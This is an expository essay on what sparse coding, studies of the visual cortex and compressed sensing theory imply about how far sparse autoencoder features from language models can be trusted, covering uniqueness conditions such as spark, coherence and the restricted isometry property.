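# What sparse coding and compressed sensing say about sparse autoencoder features

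## Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to find the variables the larger network uses. For each input, a layer of the larger network produces a list of d numbers, the activation x. In many layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but interpreting the numbers one at a time often fails because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE instead rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction represents one thing.

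Researchers in signal processing, statistics and vision neuroscience studied this kind of decomposition well before anyone applied it to language models. They proved theorems about when it has only one solution and which procedures find it. How much one can believe about SAE features depends on whether trained networks meet the assumptions of these theorems.

### The sparse linear model and superposition

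The model fits on one line:

x ≈ Dz = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₙDₙ

D is the dictionary, a matrix whose n columns, called atoms, are directions of length one. The vector z is the code. Most of its entries are zero, and the positions of the k nonzero entries are its support. Bricken and colleagues also add a constant offset to the sum. In their experiments, d was 512 and n ranged from 512 to 131,072.

When n is no larger than d, the atoms can all be orthogonal. Reading the code is then trivial, because the inner product of x with an atom is that atom's coefficient. When n is larger than d, some atoms must overlap, and the inner product with one atom also includes contributions from the atoms it overlaps with. A network holds variables in superposition when it stores more of them than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li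 and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some procedure can recover the values to a stated accuracy.

One of their examples can be checked by hand. Three atoms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first atom is active, with strength t, the input x has inner products t, −t/2 and −t/2 with the three atoms. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the code exactly, even though it has three variables and x has only two dimensions. If two atoms are active at strength t, the inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the same method finds the right atoms but at half strength. If all three are active at strength t, they cancel and x is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active atoms. Superposition therefore works to the extent that atoms are rarely active together.

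Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also occur when features are orthogonal. If two neurons represent two variables along orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both variables, but a 45-degree rotation separates the variables again.

### One objective, two unknowns

Researchers observe only x. They know neither the code nor the dictionary, and the two are unknowns of different kinds, since every activation has its own code while all activations share one dictionary. Sparse coding, the older method, looks for both by solving

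minimise Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ) over D and all the codes zᵢ, with every atom of length one

where i runs over the activations in the dataset. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the number λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller sum. The condition on length closes a loophole: without it one could double every atom, halve every coefficient, and lower the penalty for nothing. The sum of absolute values stands in for the thing one would really like to penalise, the count of active atoms, because finding the code with the fewest active atoms is NP-hard.

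Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe the usual method for solving this problem, which alternates between two steps. Sparse inference finds the best code for each activation with the dictionary held fixed, and dictionary learning improves the dictionary with the codes held fixed. Sparse inference takes the most computation because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation at every dictionary update, and again for every new input after training.

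An SAE replaces those optimisations with a formula:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, W is the encoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

So the loss has the same form as before, but sparse coding can choose any code for each activation, while an SAE must use the code its fixed formula produces. For a given dictionary, an SAE can therefore at best match the optimal sparse code. Statisticians call this use of a fixed learned function amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. The gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026)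 explains. The advantage of an SAE is that it computes the code with one matrix multiplication.

### From signals to language models

Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to natural images in the 1990s. Researchers later applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in older text models, and Klindt and colleagues collect the results. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues showed people groups of words that scored high on one coordinate, along with one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the odd one out. People found it 57% of the time with the raw vectors and 71% of the time with sparse codes. By 2021 Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

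The turn to SAEs came in 2022, when Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from sparse mixtures of random directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. They then trained an SAE on the mixtures without showing it the directions, and scored it by finding the learned atom closest to each true direction and averaging the cosine similarities. With λ in a suitable range, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was up to eight times too large. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms. The results on a six-layer language model were much less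 clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often gave conflicting results, and the team drew no firm conclusion, though one team member later suspected that too little training was the cause.

The following year, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented evidence from a language model. They trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer. They had first tried several classical dictionary-learning methods, but chose the SAE because it scales to datasets of that size and because they worried that stronger methods might find too much. SAEs have since grown much larger. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4, and that Templeton and others at Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those ever become active.

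### The argument in five premises

Suppose a trained SAE has an atom that activates on French text. To conclude that the model has a variable for French, and that this atom is that variable, we need something like the following.

1. Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, one for each variable.
2. Given the directions, the sparse code is unique.
3. The encoder finds that code.
4. The data fix the directions, and training finds them.
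5. The model computes with the variables so described.

Some direct evidence supports the idea of sparse sums. Klindt and colleagues found that an image network's representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball roughly equals its representation of a picture with both. They also cite a theorem that networks trained to classify can recover the variables behind their data up to a linear map, but they note that it assumes as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition. Other evidence counts against the assumption that each variable has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in a plane. Shi and colleagues note that correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a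 circle, so this interpretation remains contested. If a feature is a circle, an SAE still returns a dictionary, covering the circle with many atoms that are each active on a short arc. A low reconstruction error doesn't show whether those atoms represent one curved variable or many linear ones.

Some researchers now dispute superposition itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field misread its founding examples of superposition in image models, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If they are right, the sparse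 linear model still holds in its simplest form, where the atoms are the neurons, D is the identity matrix, and the code is the activation itself. An SAE would then have nothing to untangle at that layer. How widely this applies depends on the layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition among the neurons of a transformer's MLP blocks, where Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running vector that all the blocks read from and write to.

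Even with the right dictionary, the code may not be unique. In the three-atom example, the first two atoms at strength t add up to −t times the third. If coefficients may be negative, the same activation therefore has two codes, one with two active atoms and one with a single active atom, and the sparser code need not be the one that produced it. Compressed sensing rules out such ambiguity when the dictionary has low coherence, meaning that no two atoms overlap much, or satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP), meaning that it nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. If they do not, a statement such as "this feature was active on this sentence" partly reflects which code the solver tends to choose.

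An encoder that misses the code does more limited damage, at least in principle. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-pass encoder of the SAE type cannot recover all sparse codes with two or more active atoms, even when the dictionary satisfies the RIP and a per-input method would succeed. The encoder computes n numbers from d, and before the nonlinearity they can vary in only d independent ways. In tests with known codes, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAE codes had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the true ones, regardless of the number of dimensions, while an iterative solver came close to 1. When the encoder fails, features stay inactive when their variable is present, or respond to interference from others. If the dictionary is sound, one can replace the encoder with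 a better solver that uses the same atoms. But an SAE learns its dictionary through its encoder, so the dictionary may not be sound.

The data may not determine the dictionary. If two variables are always active together and at equal strength, a single atom along the sum of their directions reconstructs the data just as well, with one active coefficient instead of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions. Even when the data do determine the true features, a different set may achieve a lower training loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, and that otherwise some features shrink or vanish. A general feature such as "blue" tends to be absorbed into "blue circle" and "blue square". If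 the dictionary isn't uniquely determined, two training runs can return different dictionaries with equally good scores, and a catalogue of features describes one of those runs as much as it describes the model.

Even if all of that holds and the SAE has found the one best sparse description of the activations, the model may compute with something else. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. In its simplest example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four atoms learns one for each combination, because that needs only one active atom per input, while separate atoms for colour and shape would need two. The four atoms describe the activations perfectly,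 and more sparsely than the model's own variables do, but they don't show that the model uses colour and shape separately. The ordinary SAE loss doesn't depend on later layers, so a good loss is not evidence for or against the model using the features the SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check.

### Interpretable, recovered, used

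People who say that an SAE "found a feature" may mean any of three things, and each calls for its own test.

*Position* (2025) defines a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. In practice, this means that a description in words predicts when the feature is active. A feature is recovered when it matches a direction that generated the data. Showing this requires knowing the true directions, which Sharkey and colleagues knew for their artificial activations but nobody knows for a large language model. A feature is used when the model's later computation depends on it. Establishing this requires an intervention, such as changing the feature's coefficient and measuring the effect on later computation.

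Researchers often use interpretability as a proxy for recovery of the true features. Klindt and colleagues do so explicitly, assuming that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. That may well be so, but a mixture can still be interpretable; "blue square", for example, is a clear concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which SAEs, among other methods, gave plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Shi and colleagues report that SAE dictionaries whose atoms barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of recovery unless a random control scores much lower.

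Interventions are better evidence that a model uses a feature, though they too can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that editing a subspace of the activations can change a model's behaviour in the intended way by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. An experimenter who edits a feature and sees the expected output has therefore learned that the direction can steer the model, but not whether the model relies on it without the edit.

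## Sparse coding in the study of the visual cortex

Some thirty years ago, neuroscientists encountered the problem that a good dictionary may not match the variables a network uses. They were studying the primary visual cortex, or V1, a network they could record from but hardly edit. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons are simple cells, each of which responds to an edge or bar at one place in the visual field, one orientation and one scale. Physiologists call the pattern that drives a cell its receptive field.

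One old explanation for these receptive fields was that the cortex recodes images so that its neurons duplicate as little of each other's information as possible. The obvious statistical tool for reducing this duplication is principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, but it produces patterns that fill the whole image patch instead of picking out an edge. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that this happens because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Its components look the same for photographs as for random noise with the same pairwise correlations. Olshausen and Field proposed looking for sparseness instead, conjecturing that any one image can be represented with only a few elements from a large set.

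### Learning atoms from photographs

Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, because squared error would otherwise give most of the weight to coarse detail. They cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so x here is a list of 256 brightness values. Their dictionary had 192 atoms, which began as random noise. They tried three penalties on the coefficients, including the sum of absolute values, and all three gave qualitatively similar results.

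The algorithm alternates between sparse inference and dictionary learning. It stops adjusting the code for a patch once the objective changes by less than 1%, and after every 100 patches it changes the atoms:

change in Dᵢ ∝ average of zᵢ(x − Dz)

An atom therefore changes only in response to patches in which it is active, and it moves towards the part of those patches that the whole code does not yet reconstruct. The algorithm also rescales the atoms during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. It converged after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

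The vast majority of the learned atoms were small, oriented, edge-like patterns at various scales. They were more narrowly tuned than simple cells, with an average bandwidth (the range of spatial frequencies an atom responds to) of 1.1 octaves against about 1.5. They were also stubbier, with a length-to-width ratio of 1.3 against about 2. Still, no earlier method had produced a full set of atoms with all three properties. There were fewer atoms than pixels, although the filtering had also removed some of the effective dimensions. Superposition on the scale that SAE researchers assume played little part in this result.

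Olshausen and Field ran two checks that SAE researchers later adapted. First, they made artificial images from known sparse components, some of them overlapping, and the algorithm recovered the components. Second, they compared the learned dictionary with the random one it started from by measuring the kurtosis of the coefficients, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and grows as values pile up near zero with a few large exceptions. Kurtosis was 20 with the learned dictionary, but it was already 7 with the random one, because sparse inference pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the dictionary. Without such a baseline, a sparse code is therefore weak evidence that its dictionary captures structure in the data. Researchers train SAEs on random networks for the same reason.

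### How atoms compete

*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) gives an example in which two atoms contribute to a single number, y = z₁ + 1.3z₂. If y is 2, the codes (2, 0), (0, 1.54) and (1, 0.77) all reproduce it, but only the first two are sparse. Finding a sparse code requires each unit to adjust its activity for how much of the input the other already explains, which statisticians call explaining away. A unit that only measures how well the image matches its own atom can't make this adjustment.

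Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that when atoms overlap, a unit's response depends on which other units are active, so it is not a linear function of the image. This competition between units would explain why recorded simple cells deviate weakly from linearity.

Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen turned this competition into a circuit in 2008, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, used a version with no negative coefficients. Each atom has a unit with an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output zᵢ, comparable to its firing rate:

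τ duᵢ/dt = Dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Dᵢ·Dⱼ)zⱼ  and  zᵢ = max(uᵢ − θ, 0)

The first term is the drive, which measures how well the atom matches the image. The second makes the state decay at a rate set by the time constant τ. The third is the competition, in which every active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its own output and to the overlap between their atoms. The circuit provably settles on a code that minimises the sparse coding objective, with the threshold θ equal to λ/2 in the notation used earlier.

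If two atoms have an inner product of 0.8, the image is exactly the first atom, and the threshold is 0.1, then the drives are 1 and 0.8. Both units rise and soon pass the threshold, but the first rises faster and its output inhibits the second. The circuit settles with the first unit at z₁ = 0.9. The second unit then receives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is below the threshold, so its output returns to zero. Thresholding the drives in a single pass would have left both atoms active, at 0.9 and 0.7.

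An SAE encoder makes a single pass. Its matrix W need not be the transpose of the dictionary, so training can build in some subtraction between overlapping atoms, but that subtraction is the same linear operation for every input and can't depend on which atoms are active. On photographs, the effect of competition is large. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, trained a version of Olshausen and Field's model and found that competition raised the kurtosis from 6.6 for the drives to 197 for the coefficients.

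It is unclear whether V1 contains a circuit like the LCA. In the LCA, a unit inhibits units whose atoms overlap positively with its own and excites those whose atoms overlap negatively, whereas a real neuron generally does only one or the other. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* (2015) notes that sparse coding networks have rarely included separate inhibitory cells.

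### What resemblance was worth

Finding edge-like receptive fields in V1 is weaker evidence that V1 uses a sparse code than it would be if only sparse coding produced them. Bell and Sejnowski (1996, with a fuller account in 1997) trained a network to make its outputs as statistically independent as possible, a method called independent component analysis (ICA). Some of the filters it learned resembled Olshausen and Field's atoms and the receptive fields of simple cells. ICA in this form multiplies the image by a square matrix, so it has no overcomplete dictionary and no competition between units.

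Rehn and Sommer argue that the two methods are less independent than they seem. In practice, ICA usually seeks outputs whose distribution is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, which is close to what the sparseness penalty favours. Rehn and Sommer also point to models with quite different goals that produce fields like those of simple cells. One kind seeks responses that stay the same when the image shifts or changes size, and another seeks responses that change slowly over time. Olshausen and Field themselves thought their result unsurprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structures. I therefore think the edge detectors are rather weak evidence about the code in V1, though they are good evidence about photographs.

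In 2002 Ringach measured the range of receptive field shapes in monkey V1 and found that both models produced edge detectors that were too uniform. Real cells also include round blobs and fields with many parallel stripes. Rehn and Sommer suspected that the mismatch came from Olshausen and Field's penalty, which limits the size of the coefficients, so their own model's penalty counts the active units instead. They trained the two models on the same kind of patches, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and compared the results with 146 recorded monkey cells. Olshausen and Field's model again did not produce the blobs or the many-striped fields. Rehn and Sommer's model produced both, though its units clustered more strongly than the real cells at the most and least symmetrical shapes. Their explanation is that each unit in their model is active for far fewer patches, so its atom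 can specialise.

The sparseness level of each model was set to the value that best matched the biological data, so the match was a fit rather than a prediction. Still, both models were tuned this way and only one fit the data. The result is awkward for SAEs because the choice of penalty mattered so much. Both models reconstructed the same kind of data from sparse codes, yet they learned visibly different sets of atoms.

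### Responses nobody had trained for

Zhu and Rozell tested the theory on data that had not been used to develop it. Physiologists had documented many ways in which a simple cell's response depends on more than its receptive field. In end-stopping, for example, a cell responds more strongly as a bar lengthens to fill its receptive field, then more weakly as the bar extends past it. Zhu and Rozell learned a four-times overcomplete dictionary from natural images, ran the LCA on it, and repeated the published experiments on 72 of its units, using the same parameters throughout.

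The units showed end-stopping. Once the bar outgrows a unit's atom, the drive stops increasing but inhibition continues to grow, because units further along the same line now describe the bar better, so the unit's response falls. The model also reproduced the suppression that a large striped pattern causes, and the weaker response to a pattern when a second one lies across it.

The numbers agree less well than the curves:

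| Effect | Recorded cells | Model units |
|---|---|---|
| Change in surround suppression between low and high contrast | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Growth of the preferred pattern size at low contrast | 2.3 times | 1.16 times |
| Response with a crossing pattern, relative to the response without it, at low contrast | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| The same ratio at high contrast | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Zhu and Rozell attribute part of the shortfall to the lack of an upper limit on the units' firing rates. More surprisingly, the match depends on stopping the circuit early. They ran it for 25 time steps per frame of the moving stimulus. When they let it settle fully, it solved the sparse coding problem more accurately but matched V1 less well, because far too many units shut down completely when the pattern grew.

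Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that a rival predictive coding model with different objectives reproduces most of the same effects, though nobody had shown that it reproduces the variety of these effects across a population of cells. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* (2019) adds that most of the measured effects come from stimuli far outside the receptive field, where atoms do not overlap and the LCA has no direct connections. The mechanism can explain only the cases in which the surround is small and close by. Even so, reproducing these effects was a harder test than resemblance, because the model could have failed it.

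### Does V1 work to stay sparse?

Many recordings had found sparse activity in V1, but this was weak evidence that V1 optimises sparseness, because neurons that are merely selective are also silent most of the time. Berkes and colleagues therefore looked at how sparseness changes. They reasoned that if V1 optimises sparseness, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and less sparse when something disrupts the competition between neurons. They first confirmed both predictions in a sparse coding model with 48 units.

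Two of their three measures used the same formula:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/N)

For population sparseness, the values of r are the firing rates of N neurons at one moment, and for lifetime sparseness they are the firing rates of one neuron at N moments. S is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. The third measure was the share of units below a firing threshold.

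The first experiment used 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, when they are adults. Each watched scenes from a film while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79, and the neurons' activity became more interdependent. In the second experiment, three adult rats watched a film of a walk in the woods, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. Earlier work suggested that the anaesthetic disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves its visual input mostly intact, so if the cortex were coding sparsely, its activity should have become less sparse. Instead, all three measures rose. Anaesthesia lowers background firing, which can raise S by itself, but the share of quiet units also rose, and a uniform drop in firing doesn't affect that measure.

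Each electrode picked up several neurons at once, which makes the absolute sparseness values too low but should matter less for comparisons. The rat data came from only 39 of these multi-neuron units. Berkes and colleagues concluded that sparse activity in V1 is probably a side effect of selectivity, or partly of the anaesthesia used in earlier studies.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied to the ferret experiment. They simulated a network of spiking neurons that adjust their thresholds to hold a target firing rate. Sparseness fell during learning when the network began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it began with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both versions ended at a similar level of sparseness, and their receptive fields matched 250 recorded macaque fields about equally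 well.

Olshausen and Field's own program also produced a less sparse code as its atoms lengthened, if they started out short. Short atoms needed large coefficients to rebuild an image, and the penalty suppressed most of those coefficients at first. This can happen only if atoms can change length, and Berkes and colleagues had fixed the length of theirs at one to avoid such confounds. The spiking network doesn't depend on changes in atom length, so the reply to the ferret data still holds.

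If the trend depends on the starting point, however, rising sparseness would not have supported sparse coding either, and Zylberberg and DeWeese accept that one can infer little from such trends about what a network optimises. Their reply also does not address the rat results. They concede that the difference between waking and anaesthetised animals may be a further problem, and that growing correlations between neurons are hard to reconcile with the idea of removing redundancy.

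Other recordings fit the theory better. Zylberberg and DeWeese cite experiments in which stimulating more of the visual field made V1 responses sparser and less correlated, possibly through inhibition between cells, as competition would predict. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) found that individual cells were more selective during active vision than when an image was flashed. The developmental evidence was still unfavorable in 2021, when *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* said that direct tests had found either no evidence that sparse coding emerges or evidence of the opposite.

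### The equivalent evidence for an SAE

Sparse coding became a serious theory of V1 because its learned features resembled the receptive fields of V1 cells. The arguments that changed the theory came from the full range of receptive field shapes, from responses outside the problem the model was trained on, and from experiments that could have contradicted it. SAE research has a counterpart to each of these, though some match more closely than others.

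Olshausen and Field learned their atoms from photographs and compared them with cells in the visual cortex, which had played no part in the training. An SAE learns its atoms from the same activations that researchers want it to explain, so good reconstruction is not a similarly independent check. The closest equivalent is interpretability. An overview by Klindt and colleagues lists it as the finding of each of three SAE studies, in which people judged it from examples or an automatic method scored it. Training with several different objectives produced edge-like atoms because photographs contain many edges. Similarly, several methods might produce a feature for French because the text contains French, regardless of how the model uses it.

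A counterpart to Ringach's measurements would compare a random sample of SAE features, including those that nobody can describe, with variables known by some other means. Nobody has such variables for a large language model. Zhu and Rozell's kind of test is easier to copy. One can hold the dictionary and a feature's description fixed, then predict the feature's activity on kinds of input that were not used to produce either.

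Of the evidence from V1, sparseness itself transfers least well to SAEs. Berkes and colleagues could test whether V1 becomes sparse without being forced to, whereas the training loss forces SAE codes to be sparse. The claim about a language model is also different, because it is that later layers read the variables and doesn't require the model to compute them through competition. Testing this claim requires interventions, which are easier in a language model. Anaesthesia changed many things at once in three rats, while a researcher can remove one direction from an activation, leave the rest of the network alone and run the same input again.

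## When a known dictionary fixes the code

Removing a direction from an activation is informative only if the direction was active in it, and researchers use the code to tell whether it was. But even with exactly the right dictionary D, an activation x may have more than one code z. The equation x = Dz is d equations in n unknowns, and when n is larger than d it has infinitely many solutions. Sparse coding relies on there being only one sparse solution.

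With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1, 1) has two exact codes that use two atoms and no negative coefficients. The first code puts 1 on each of the first two atoms. The second puts 1.25 on the third atom, which gives (1, 0.75), and 0.25 on the second atom to make up the rest. Counting active atoms can't distinguish these codes, but a penalty on the sum of absolute values favors the second, whose sum is 1.5 rather than 2. The penalty would favor it even if a network had built the activation from the first two atoms. Someone reading that code would then conclude that the first variable was absent when it was at full strength.

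### Spark

Whether two different sparse codes can give the same activation depends on the spark of the dictionary D. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that can be combined, with nonzero coefficients, to give zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a k-sparse code, which has at most k active atoms, is unique if the spark is above 2k. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries because each code contributes at most k. So some set of at most 2k atoms combines to give zero, which contradicts a spark above 2k.

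The condition is also necessary if coefficients may have either sign. When 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, some combination of them equals zero, and moving half its terms to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation. In the planar example, 0.8 times the first atom plus 0.6 times the second equals the third, so the spark is 3 and only codes with one active atom are guaranteed to be unique.

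Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Atoms drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution reach that maximum with probability one. A fairly small SAE might have d = 768, n = 4,096 and k = 40. If its atoms were random, its spark would be 769, and every code with up to 384 active atoms would be unique. Donoho and Tanner (2005) note in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for uniqueness with random atoms, so 81 would be enough here.

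This result has limited practical use. Computing the spark of a given dictionary requires a search through subsets of atoms, and so, generally, does finding the sparse code. There are roughly 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active atoms out of 4,096. The theorem also holds when two very different codes produce activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place, but nobody could tell those codes apart in real data.

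### Coherence and basis pursuit

Coherence is much easier to compute, since it needs only the overlaps between pairs of atoms, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose p atoms are dependent, and let c be the coefficient with the largest absolute value in the combination that adds up to zero. Take the inner product of the whole combination with the atom that c multiplies. That atom contributes c, and the other p − 1 terms must cancel it. Each of them is at most μ|c| in size, where μ is the coherence. Hence (p − 1)μ is at least 1, and p is at least 1 + 1/μ. Together with the result on spark, this means that a k-sparse code is unique whenever

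k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Donoho and Elad published this bound in 2003. It guarantees more than uniqueness, because under the same condition one can find the code without a search, by a method called basis pursuit:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x

This is the sparse coding objective with no reconstruction error allowed, and standard linear programming solves it. To see why it finds the sparse code, let h be any other solution minus that code, so that Dh = 0. The inner-product argument, applied to each entry of h in turn, shows that no entry's absolute value exceeds μ/(1 + μ) times ‖h‖₁. The k entries on the support of the sparse code therefore contribute at most kμ/(1 + μ) of ‖h‖₁, which is less than half under the Donoho–Elad condition. Adding h to the sparse code can lower the sum of absolute values by at most the contribution from these k entries, but it raises the sum by the full contribution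 from the other entries, which is larger, so the sparse code has the smallest sum.

In the planar example the coherence is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, which again covers one active atom.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, coherence has a floor, known as the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dictionary reaches this floor only if every pair of atoms overlaps by the same amount and the atoms cover all directions evenly. The three atoms at 120 degrees in the earlier example reach it. For d = 768 and n = 4,096, the floor is 0.033, so the Donoho–Elad bound covers at most 15 active atoms. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

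Actual dictionaries have coherence above the floor. Two random atoms in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, but the largest overlap among 8.4 million pairs is around 0.19, and the bound then covers only three active atoms. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) applied the bound to language models and concluded that the number of active atoms it covers grows only as the square root of d. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is at most about 24. They also found that K-SVD, a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, produces highly coherent dictionaries by default, and they call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends on a single pair of atoms. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp reduced this dependence by using cumulative coherence, which adds up the overlaps between one atom and several others.

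### Every code or almost every code

In experiments, basis pursuit recovers codes with far more active atoms than the coherence bound guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424, so the bound guaranteed recovery only for codes with one active atom. They then ran basis pursuit on signals generated from random sparse codes, and it recovered the codes with up to 26 active atoms.

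Part of the gap arises because coherence reduces all the overlaps to the largest one. The restricted isometry property (RIP) takes whole groups of atoms into account. A dictionary has the RIP of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z with at most s active atoms

If δ is below 1 for s = 2k, different k-sparse codes always produce different activations. The activations are also at least √(1 − δ) times as far apart as the codes, which rules out the near-ties that the spark condition allows. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, δ = 0.41 for s = 2k is small enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse code.

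This condition is hard to check. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it requires testing every combination of atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with k = 40 has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80. Mathematicians have therefore mostly proved guarantees for random dictionaries instead of verifying particular ones. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary recovers every k-sparse code if d is at least 11.7k(1.5 + ln(n/k)). For 40 active atoms out of 4,096, that requires about 2,870 dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most 8 active atoms.

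The rest of the gap comes from requiring success on every code. If one instead fixes a code first and then draws the dictionary at random, basis pursuit very probably recovers that code when

d/n ≥ 2(k/n) ln(n/k)

Multiplying through by n gives d ≥ 2k ln(n/k), which is about 370 for n = 4,096 and k = 40, so 768 dimensions are enough. This is the leading term of a bound in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010). The full bound adds 5k/4, which raises the figure to about 420. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) locates the point where recovery switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Its formula gives about 246 dimensions here, and its theorem gives a success probability of at least 99% at 768.

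For d = 768 and n = 4,096, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Which codes | Active atoms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, if the dictionary met the Welch bound | Every code | 15 |
| Coherence, typical random dictionary | Every code | 3 |
| Rudelson's bound, random dictionary | Every code | 8 |
| d ≥ 2k ln(n/k), random dictionary | Almost every code | 104 |
| Threshold of Amelunxen and colleagues, random dictionary | Almost every code | About 180 |

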